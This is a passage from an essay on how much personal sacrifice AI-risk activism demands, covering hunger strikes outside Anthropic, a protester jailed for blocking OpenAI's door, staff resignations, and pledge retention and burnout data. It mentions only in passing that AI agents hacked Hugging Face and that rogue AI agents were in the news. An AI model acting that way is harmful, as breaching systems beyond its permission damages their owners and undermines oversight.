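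Neither of the 2025 strikes won its demand, and both companies kept developing AI. Callender's main target is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better versions of themselves. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists his eight conditions for ending his strike. Anthropic could meet two on its own, by putting a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products, or by halting AI development and spending at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Governments could meet two more, by ratifying a treaty to stop AI development or by using executive powers to halt self-improvement in the US. The other four are a breakdown of civil infrastructure, a credible new theory of how agents make decisions, a decline in his health past limits he has set, and his own decision that his time would be better spent elsewhere.

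Setting conditions for stopping is much better than making an open-ended vow. But health limits protect a hunger striker only partly, because serious damage can come without much warning and hunger can affect the judgement he needs to apply them. The last condition amounts to asking whether a smaller sacrifice would achieve as much, and he could also have asked that on the first day.

The warning label is a fairly modest request, given that Anthropic had already told investors that advanced AI could pose existential risks. But the company has a reason to refuse, because a company that gives in to one hunger striker can expect others, and Callender plans to take the same demand to OpenAI if he succeeds. He told followers that a long strike would be bad press for Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*. If he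 is right, the pressure on the company grows only as he gets closer to serious injury.

Hunger strikes have achieved more in other settings. Khalid stopped after his prison's governor agreed to meet him, and he then received withheld mail and clothes and more freedom to have visitors. The prison was responsible for keeping him alive and could easily grant those things. Associated Press' *Indian activist Wangchuk ends 26-day hunger strike* (2026) reports that Sonam Wangchuk's strike that year helped a youth movement grow into one of India's largest protests in recent years. When he stopped, the protesters still hadn't won the education minister's resignation. Wangchuk was already a prominent activist, while Callender is much less well known, and Anthropic doesn't have a prison's duty of care towards him.

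Ordinary marches have drawn more people to the same buildings. Nearly 200 protesters gathered outside Anthropic in March 2026, with Trazzi as an organiser and Reichstadter taking part, according to Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself*. In London, a PauseAI protest in summer 2025 drew a few dozen people and a march in February 2026 drew about 300, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. Trazzi's strike fell between the two London protests and may have helped a little, but a simpler explanation for the growth is that a second group, Pull the Plug, helped organise the later one.

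Reichstadter's children would also have suffered if he had died or become seriously ill. The parent, who is the only adult in the household, should rule out a hunger strike for that reason alone.

It is also hard to be sure that a hunger strike is freely chosen. Trazzi copied Reichstadter, and a second protester, Sky Parker, joined Callender for a planned four days. The clearest effect of these strikes so far is that other people have stopped eating too. These protesters may all have thought it through carefully, but someone who is frightened, depressed or keen to belong may find it hard to say no. A person in that state needs a doctor and friends who will tell them to eat.

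### Kaufmyn's week in jail

On 22 February 2025, members of the protest group Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it to demand a permanent global ban on developing superintelligence. OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters they could continue on the pavement a few feet away, but Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, refused to move. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* describes her as probably the first person to go to jail over an anti-AI protest.

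She argued at her trial that the blockade was necessary to prevent a catastrophe, and Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for her. The jury rejected that defence in June 2026 and convicted her of four misdemeanours, though the judge dismissed one on free-speech grounds. Her 14-day jail sentence came to seven days in practice, and she began serving it on 14 August, aged 69. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* adds that she must stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and pay fines and fees, which she can work off with 128 hours of community service.

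Kaufmyn chose this more freely than most people could, because she had served short jail terms for other causes, knew what to expect, and had no job to lose. The parent would lose about $850 in pay during a week in jail and would need someone to look after the child day and night. At the parent's wage, 128 hours is worth about $2,800, more than the $2,000 they have left over in a year. A conviction could also make it harder to find the next job.

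The blockade got Kaufmyn a trial, and the trial got Russell's warning into the news, which is more than she would have achieved by moving to the pavement. But OpenAI changed nothing, and Stop AI doesn't seem to have grown much. About 20 members came to its press conference before the trial, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. About 20 people came to the one after her sentence. The group has since turned to City Hall, where members can legally ask supervisors for help.

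Pull the Plug has found ways to get attention with less sacrifice. One of its members climbed on a chair at a London AI conference and gave an angry speech, which drew 153,000 likes on Instagram and coverage in the Washington Post. Her speech annoyed the audience for a few minutes, but padlocking a door is more serious because it could slow people down in a fire. San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end.

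### Whether visible sacrifice persuades people

Giving something up can show that a person means what they say. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation and religion* (2009) that people are more likely to adopt a belief from someone whose actions would make little sense if that person didn't hold it. But sincere people can be wrong, so the effect of a sacrifice depends on whether others doubted the person's sincerity.

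Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI company's employee sincerely believes a warning. The listener also thinks such warnings are right 30% of the time when they are sincere and 10% when they aren't. The chance that the warning is right is then 20%. If sincere employees are four times as likely to resign and forfeit shares, the resignation changes the odds of sincerity:

odds after = odds before × 4 = 4 to 1, or 80%

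The chance that the warning is right rises to 26%. Suppose instead that the listener starts out 95% sure that a protester is sincere. By the same reasoning, a hunger strike raises that to almost 99%, but it raises the chance that the protester is right only from 29% to just under 30%. These figures are invented, but they suggest why a hunger strike is a poor way to convince people. Hardly anyone doubts Callender's sincerity. Many people did suspect that AI companies' warnings were marketing, and Coxon's post addressed that suspicion directly.

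Experiments suggest that extreme protest tactics can also reduce support for the movements that use them. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff described protests to volunteers and found this effect for tactics such as blocking a motorway. But they measured short-term reactions to descriptions, and the same tactics can be good at attracting news coverage. A blockade could also help other groups while making its own group unpopular. For *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Ostarek and colleagues surveyed people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted the M25 motorway in 2022. They reported that people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. This is a correlation, and it may not apply to hunger strikes, which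 harm the protester rather than disrupting other people's travel.

PauseAI's recruitment figures are the most direct evidence about AI. Volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. The figures come from a Guardian report, which Formosa Deportiva reprinted in *Pull the plug*. srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji* also credits them to the Guardian.

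Coxon's resignation therefore brought in at most about 580 extra volunteers that week. Some of them may have signed up because of PauseAI's protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week, or because months of news about rogue AI agents had already alarmed them. The first doubling followed a hack in which nobody sacrificed anything. Signing up is also a small step. If one in 20 of the 580 gave an hour a week for a year, they would contribute about 1,500 hours in total, or three-quarters of one full-time job.

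Other campaigns have grown quickly without anyone making a sacrifice. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a charity that opposes badly planned data centres, told the Guardian that its supporter list had grown from 400 to 4,000. *Go mobilize*, which compares AI protests with earlier ones against genetically modified crops, argues that sudden events were crucial in turning European opinion towards regulation. Coxon's post may have been such an event because it came just after the Hugging Face hack. The pollster David Shor, quoted by thezvi, found that AI's importance to US voters rose as much in one week that autumn as in the whole previous year, though it still ranked 22nd of 39 issues.

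The next resignation may not get as much attention as Coxon's. Robert O'Callahan later left Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and far fewer people heard about it. Attention also doesn't necessarily change policy. Weeks after Coxon resigned, Donald Trump said he wanted AI companies to police themselves.

### The critics' case

Some of the strongest criticism comes from inside the movement. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI, told the Guardian that disruptive direct action is "extremely counterproductive" because it would provoke a reaction from wider society and let AI companies portray campaigners as criminals. The research supports him on blockades, but less clearly on resignations, which disrupt only the employer.

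Jail can also weaken a group by taking away the people who run it. Just Stop Oil announced in 2025 that it was stopping its protests, saying it had won its demand for no new oil and gas licences. But Index on Censorship reported that marchers at its last London demonstration carried as many pictures of jailed activists as messages about the climate. By then, a few courts had given its members months in prison for actions that might once have led to fines. Someone who plans on a week in jail may get a much longer sentence.

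Another objection is that extreme acts put pressure on other people. Fournes published a post called "Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything" after Coxon resigned, and a reader who can't afford to drop anything may conclude that they don't care enough. After someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of AI safety campaigners, told Fortune (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026) that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious followers even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned in the same article against confusing violent groups with those that want regulation or a pause. A peaceful hunger striker isn't responsible for a firebomb, but campaigners can reasonably be expected to notice when frightened people are copying them and to say plainly that nobody should.

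Movements may also reward display over usefulness. A hunger strike makes headlines, while a volunteer who spends the same month checking the wording of a bill gets no attention. If campaigners admire whoever suffers most, people will compete to suffer. The AI researcher David Krueger suggested that Kaufmyn could go down in history as the "Rosa Parks of AI risk". She played down the comparison because her sentence was so short, and IBTimes UK's *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ* reports that she denied wanting to be a martyr. Her attitude is healthier than the comparison. Protesters can reasonably want publicity, since a protest that nobody hears about persuades nobody. But they would be wrong to choose a more painful act over an equally effective one because it looks more impressive.

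### Whether any of these acts could be obligatory

A hunger strike over AI isn't obligatory for anyone. The personal prerogative required even the engineer's life, but only for a large enough reduction in the chance of extinction. Nobody has evidence that a hunger strike would achieve such a reduction, or even that its effect would be good overall, and a letter or a march carries almost none of the danger. Even Singer asks people to give up only what would help. A hunger strike isn't clearly supererogatory either, because an act has to do some good to go beyond duty. Friends can admire a striker's courage and still urge them to stop.

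Going to jail for blocking a door isn't obligatory either, for similar but weaker reasons. The physical danger is usually smaller, and a trial can publicize a warning. An obligation to risk jail is easier to imagine for an employee who finds test results showing that a new system would help users make a dangerous virus. Keeping quiet could be wrong if managers and regulators had ignored the results, and publishing them would break the law but would probably stop the release. That employee would have good evidence and no less drastic option left, and none of the protesters could show that they were in that position.

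Resignation is the most likely of these acts to be a duty, because it can be a way of not causing harm. O'Callahan wrote that AI was progressing too fast, "so I had to quit". Someone who believes that their own work is making a catastrophe more likely has a stronger reason to stop than a bystander has to help. The defence that a replacement would do the same work is weak, though it is stronger if the employee could make the company safer by staying. The duty is to stop the dangerous work, which may be possible by moving to another team, and it does not include posting publicly about the decision.

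If Coxon was right about what his research contributed to, he may have been obliged to stop, and waiting two months for the shares would have been hard to justify because he had equity elsewhere to fall back on. The engineer, with ten years' living expenses saved, would have no better excuse for waiting if they had the same job. A colleague on a work visa with a sick child could reasonably take several months to find another job before leaving. An office cleaner on the parent's income would contribute so little to the danger that they needn't leave.

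## Keeping a commitment going when the matter is urgent

People who take up AI safety work are far more likely to burn out and stop after years of giving up money, evenings and sleep than to resign in public or go to jail. A forum post credits the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson with the argument that giving away 10% of your income may do more good than giving away 90%, because someone who gives 90% will very likely quit within a few years, while someone who gives 10% can expect to keep going for life.

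Suppose the first person lasts three years and the second lasts 40, on the same steady pay.

0.9 × 3 = 2.7 years' income

0.1 × 40 = 4 years' income

The person giving 10% takes 27 years to match the other's total, so the smaller share is better only if money given decades from now still matters. If only the next five years count, the person giving 10% contributes half a year's income, less than a fifth of what the other gives.

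| Years that matter | 90% for three years, then nothing | 10% throughout | 90% for three years, then 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| 27 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| 40 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 6.4 |

The last column shows someone who drops back to 10% instead of quitting, and it beats the other two in every row. So the argument applies only to people who would give up altogether after a few hard years. The engineer could afford to try it. Giving $180,000 a year while spending $90,000 would take their savings from $900,000 to $690,000 over three years, which is still more than seven years' living expenses. They wouldn't have to stop for lack of money, but they might stop out of resentment or because they felt they had done their share.

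People also don't know how many years matter. If there is a probability p that only the next five count, and otherwise all 40 do, then giving 10% yields 0.5p + 4(1 − p) on average, which is less than 2.7 if p is above about 37%. Forecasts of advanced AI vary so widely that sensible people will disagree about whether p is that high.

The same post also argues that someone who would stop trying to do good after five years without a result may achieve more by choosing projects that are more likely to succeed. If each year's work has a 1% chance of success, there is a 95% chance that five years will produce nothing. A graduate who knows they would quit at that point could spend a day a week on something that visibly helps, such as teaching newcomers.

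### Whether short timelines justify exhaustion

People who expect dangerous AI within five years may be wrong about the date, which is one reason not to conclude from the first row of the table that they should work every waking hour. Anna Salamon, who helped found the Center for Applied Rationality, a charity that runs workshops on reasoning, told herself in 2009 that she needed to work hard for only five years or so, perhaps ten. She expected to be a negligible part of the effort after that, so she thought it was fine to cut corners. More than a decade later, she still didn't think she was negligible.

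Working to exhaustion can become counterproductive quite quickly. Suppose someone gets 50% more done by working 60 hours a week instead of 40. After two years they are a full year's work ahead, but if they then need a year off to recover, they lose the whole advantage. Even the 50% gain is optimistic. John Pencavel (2014), in *The Productivity of Working Hours*, studied records of British munitions workers during the First World War and found that they produced little more in a 70-hour week than in a 56-hour one.

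Tired people also judge badly, often without noticing. In *The cumulative cost of additional wakefulness*, Van Dongen and colleagues (2003) restricted healthy adults' sleep for two weeks. By the end, people who got six hours a night or less did as badly on some tests as people who had gone up to two nights without sleep, yet they were largely unaware of how much their performance had declined.

AI safety work can do harm, so bad judgement matters a great deal. *A simple argument for trying less hard* (2026) argues that people should therefore keep checking whether theirs is doing so, and that pushing hard towards a goal leads them to bend the evidence and leaves them less room to think. Work that is 60% likely to help, and would otherwise do equal harm, has an average net effect of 20% of the possible benefit. If someone works 50% more but checks less, and the chance of helping falls to 55%,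 the net effect is 1.5 × 10%, or 15%, which is a quarter less than before. Someone who starts at 90% and falls to 85% still comes out ahead, so the argument is strongest for people who are unsure whether their work helps.

These odds are invented, and the post gives no evidence of how much effort distorts judgement. It also says the reasons for trying harder might outweigh this risk. One commenter thought the real problem was rushing in a direction chosen in advance, since careful reflection is hard work too. That seems right, and it means a person can work long hours if they keep spending some of that time asking whether the project is a mistake.

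Another reason for restraint is that a person's effort may matter most later. Their skills and contacts grow, and the chance to use them can come suddenly, as it would for an employee who finds alarming test results. Someone who has already burned out will miss that chance. But people who expect AI systems to take over most research soon can argue the opposite, because what humans do before then may count for more than what they do afterwards. They have good reason to work harder now, perhaps 50 hours a week with fewer holidays, but not to the point of exhaustion, since even two years is much too long to go without proper sleep.

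### What an emergency can justify

Salamon wrote *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (2022) after several people told her that they were putting parts of normal life on hold because AI risk was an emergency. She argues that whether this makes sense depends on how long the emergency will last and how well anyone knows what to do about it.

In a short emergency, she thinks it can be reasonable to skip meals, sleep, exercise, housework and leisure, to run up credit card debt, and to call in favours from friends. Each of these gives a person more to work with now but less later. Someone with five hours left to fix a problem may do best by staying awake, but someone with a year will probably get more done by going to bed. The limits also differ, since most people can neglect housework for much longer than they can go without sleep.

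Knowing what to do matters even more to her. Someone who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage knows what the money is for, so it may be worth working long hours at a job that leaves them too drained to think. She believes nobody has an accurate picture of what to do about AI. A friend of hers complained after a gathering of prominent effective altruists that people asked one another which of 30 organisations they worked for, though everyone agreed that none had more than a 0.1% chance of saving the world. Together, those chances add up to at most 3%.

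Salamon concludes that most people should build abilities that help in many situations, such as scientific knowledge, engineering skill, honesty and practice at finishing projects with others. She also wants them to keep their friendships and their hopes of having a family, though she says this is probably the hardest of her opinions to justify. Her advice is so vague that the engineer could count a year spent restoring a boat as practice at finishing projects. She also understates how clear some tasks are. A volunteer who has until Friday to comment on a draft law knows what to write and when to stop, and can reasonably give up a night's sleep to finish it.

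She describes a better reaction to an emergency, in which people drop habits and obligations they never really cared about. She tells the two reactions apart by looking at whether people's general abilities are improving or getting worse. Someone who has started exercising, studying and facing awkward conversations has probably had a useful shock. Someone who lives on stimulants, in a house nobody would want to live in, and says they have no time to read a textbook is wearing themselves out.

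She also warns that many people treat all kinds of things as emergencies worth spending long-term resources on, and she suspects this makes no sense. Some of the people she has seen burn out were doing machine learning internships that had little to do with the danger. A reader who reviewed the post suggests that such claims spread partly because anyone who can persuade people there is an emergency immediately gets a lot of attention and work from them. The reviewer also admits to finding emergencies attractive because they remove the need to weigh options.

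Readers of appeals like Fournes's "Drop Everything" can ask what exactly they are supposed to do, by what date, and what would be lost if they started three weeks later. If the appeal contains no answers to these questions, it may still be right about the danger, but it's a poor reason to quit a job.

### The case for putting up with more discomfort

Salamon grants that many people are too averse to risk and discomfort. She also agrees that people working 60 hours a week would probably achieve more than people working 35 if only one engineering project mattered and each person were useful to it for just a year or two, but she objects that AI safety isn't like that.

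*Astronomical Waste & Conscientious Objection* goes further and compares AI safety to a war effort, in which some people campaign to slow AI down, which is often unpopular and badly paid, while others do more comfortable technical work. It argues that conscientious objectors in the Second World War kept their honour by doing work at least as miserable as the soldiers' was. In 1944 some of them volunteered for a starvation experiment at the University of Minnesota. The paper suggests that people with comfortable roles in AI safety likewise owe hard work to those with harder ones.

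The post deliberately leaves out burnout, which is a large omission. The misery of the starvation experiment's volunteers was useful only because doctors needed to know how to feed starving people. But the appeal to fairness has some force. An engineer who enjoys their research and gives $20,000 a year without noticing has little ground for complaint if a campaigner asks them to do a dull or embarrassing job as well.

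Distinguishing discomfort from damage helps people keep a commitment going. Calling 40 strangers about a bill and telling a manager that a project isn't working are both unpleasant, but a person recovers from either within days. Months of short sleep and a growing credit card balance are different, because each week makes the next one harder. The risk of burnout doesn't justify avoiding every unpleasant task, but people who can do those tasks don't need to make themselves ill to prove their commitment.

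### Evidence on retention and burnout

The most detailed figures on how long people keep a commitment come from Giving What We Can's lifelong pledge to give a tenth of income. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, estimated that 59% of pledgers record a donation in their first year and about 30% do so five years later. Giving What We Can also published the figures by the year people pledged.

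| Year of pledge | Pledgers | Recorded a gift in first year | One year later | Three years later | Five years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 394 | 57% | 42% | 33% | 30% |
| 2016 | 960 | 48% | 35% | 33% | 30% |
| 2018 | 605 | 58% | 41% | 31% | 23% |
| 2020 | 1,018 | 71% | 51% | 37% | No data |

Most of the loss comes early. Whitfield's model of the share still recording gifts t years after the first is

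27.8% + 31.6% × 0.52ᵗ

Over 35 years, that adds up to about ten years of recorded giving per person, though the model extrapolates from only a decade of data.

This is a problem for Wilkinson's argument, which assumed that people who give 10% carry on for life. Ten years at 10% comes to about one year's income, and someone giving 90% would overtake that in about 14 months. People who give 90% may also stop sooner than expected. The argument depends on how the share people give affects how long they continue, which nobody seems to have measured.

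Pledgers don't have to record their gifts, so some who disappear from the data may still be donating. Whitfield's surveys suggested that unrecorded gifts add only about 14% to recorded donations. The data may also still include regular donations that people have stopped making, and correcting for those could lower the lifetime figure by 20% or more. Whitfield said in a comment under the report's summary that there was no reliable estimate of how many people fulfil the pledge.

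Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* found that pledgers drop out even faster than Whitfield estimated, but that those who stay give more over time. People who made a temporary trial pledge first were much more likely to keep going. The trial may have helped them form a habit, or screened out people who would have quit anyway, since only about one trial pledge in ten led to a lifelong one. Either way, it seems sensible to try a commitment for a year before promising it for life.

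The evidence on burnout is thinner. In *Psychological Distress, Depression, Anxiety, and Burnout among International Humanitarian Aid Workers*, Lopes Cardozo and colleagues (2012) followed 212 staff from 19 organisations, starting before they went abroad. About 10% had symptoms of depression before they left, and 20% did both when they returned and three to six months later. But more than a quarter had dropped out of the study by then, and there was no comparison group of people who stayed at home. Aid workers also face disease and violence that most AI safety workers don't.

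For *Fighting racism, battling burnout* (2019), Paul Gorski interviewed 30 American racial justice activists who had burned out. They blamed the emotional strain of the work, hostility from opponents and conflict within their own movement. The interviews can suggest causes of burnout but can't show how common it is, because Gorski spoke only to people who had experienced it.

Surveys of effective altruists have a similar weakness. *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results* drew on 352 responses and found that depression and anxiety were the most common problems, but its organisers wanted to learn about people's experiences, not to measure how many were ill. A 2018 survey did try to measure the effects of mental illness. In the previous two weeks, its 303 respondents had together worked 16,737 hours and lost 1,758 to mental illness, an average of nearly six hours lost each. People with mental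 health problems were probably more likely to answer. Those more involved in effective altruism had slightly better mental health, but the difference could easily have been due to chance, and people who became ill may have stopped being involved before the survey.

There appears to be no similar long-term study of AI safety workers. Salamon's impression that too many of them burn out comes from people she has met, and she can't compare them with software engineers or nurses. Researchers could learn more by asking newcomers about their hours, sleep and mood every six months for several years, and by making a particular effort to find those who had left.

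### How a commitment goes wrong

Guilt is a poor guide to whether someone is doing enough. *Escaping the anxiety trap* points out that people who aim to do as much as they can will never finish, because however much they do this week, just as much remains to be done. A warning sign is guilt that doesn't ease after a large donation or a productive month. In *You're enough*, a productivity coach describes seeing many ambitious effective altruists fall short of unrealistic expectations. People with a new chronic illness are especially likely to keep comparing themselves with what they could do before. The coach works under 40 hours a week on average for health reasons and found that hard to accept.

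Isolation makes such expectations harder to correct. Many people have told Salamon that they lost their serious hobbies or intellectual interests because of effective altruism or AI safety. Someone who drops their choir and their old friends may have only colleagues with the same workload to ask whether it is reasonable. Anyone who hasn't had a long conversation with somebody outside AI safety in the past month should probably arrange one.

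Dependants are often the first people harmed by someone's commitment, and they are often slow to complain. A young child can't argue that AI timelines are uncertain, so the parent has to look for missed dental appointments and for weeks when the babysitter puts the child to bed more often than the parent does. A partner may have agreed to six hard months and then found that nobody mentioned stopping when the six months were over.

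Relying on one employer or funder for everything is dangerous even when the work is going well. Someone whose salary, visa, flatmates and references all come through one organisation will find it very hard to say that its main project does harm. They can test how dependent they are by asking whether they could leave within three months and still pay the rent. If not, they need to build up savings or contacts elsewhere before taking on another responsibility.

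Leaders, even sincere ones, can also gain free labour, donations and status from other people's sacrifices. Salamon has described organisations that want staff to believe in their plan so that they will work hard and stay loyal, and staff who adopt the belief because they want to advance. It's a bad sign if a leader on a comfortable salary urges volunteers to quit their jobs, answers a request for a week off by talking about extinction, or treats people who leave as traitors. A newcomer can ask who last refused a request and what happened to them.

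### Setting a limit and reviewing it

It is better to decide in advance how much to give, because people who decide only when someone asks tend to do so under pressure.

1. Write down a limit on money, weekly hours and anything else at risk, such as nights away from a child. Anyone who shares the household's money or child care has to agree to it.
2. Choose a reviewer who doesn't work in AI safety and gains nothing from the work. They could be a sister, an old friend or a doctor.
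3. Put four dates a year in the calendar. Before each one, send the reviewer the written limit, the actual hours and donations, and the current savings.
4. Write down what would justify doing more, less or nothing.

These conditions are only examples, and people in poor health may need stricter ones.

| Invented person | Usual limit | Do more if | Do less if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | $30,000 a year and 45 hours of work a week | They would give the same again without regret | They sleep under seven hours a night for two weeks | They come to think the work does harm |
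| Parent | $440 a year and one evening a week | Savings reach $22,000, enough for six months | The child is unhappy about the evenings | They lose their job |
| Graduate, living with family | 40 hours a week and one full day off | A supervisor offers a paid place | They stop seeing friends | Their runway rule says so, or a doctor does |

The reviewer doesn't need an opinion about AI. A friend who thinks the subject is silly can still notice that someone has lost weight or stopped mentioning their children. Somebody in the field who has no stake in the project should separately judge whether the research is any good.

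People should be free to cut their hours at any time, but should wait until a review before raising them, because the pressure to do more is usually strongest when they are least able to judge it. But someone as comfortable as the engineer is more likely to find excuses for giving less money, so they should also wait for a review before cutting their donations, unless their income falls or they become ill.

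The limit needs an exception for real emergencies. The engineer could exceed it for up to two weeks for a task with a known end, such as checking a dangerous system before its release, and then rest for a week. They might do this twice a year. They should tell the reviewer before agreeing to a third time, because by then overwork is becoming normal.

People who stop giving can start again later. If the parent loses their job and gives nothing for a year, they can go back to giving $440 when they find work, without making up the missed donation.
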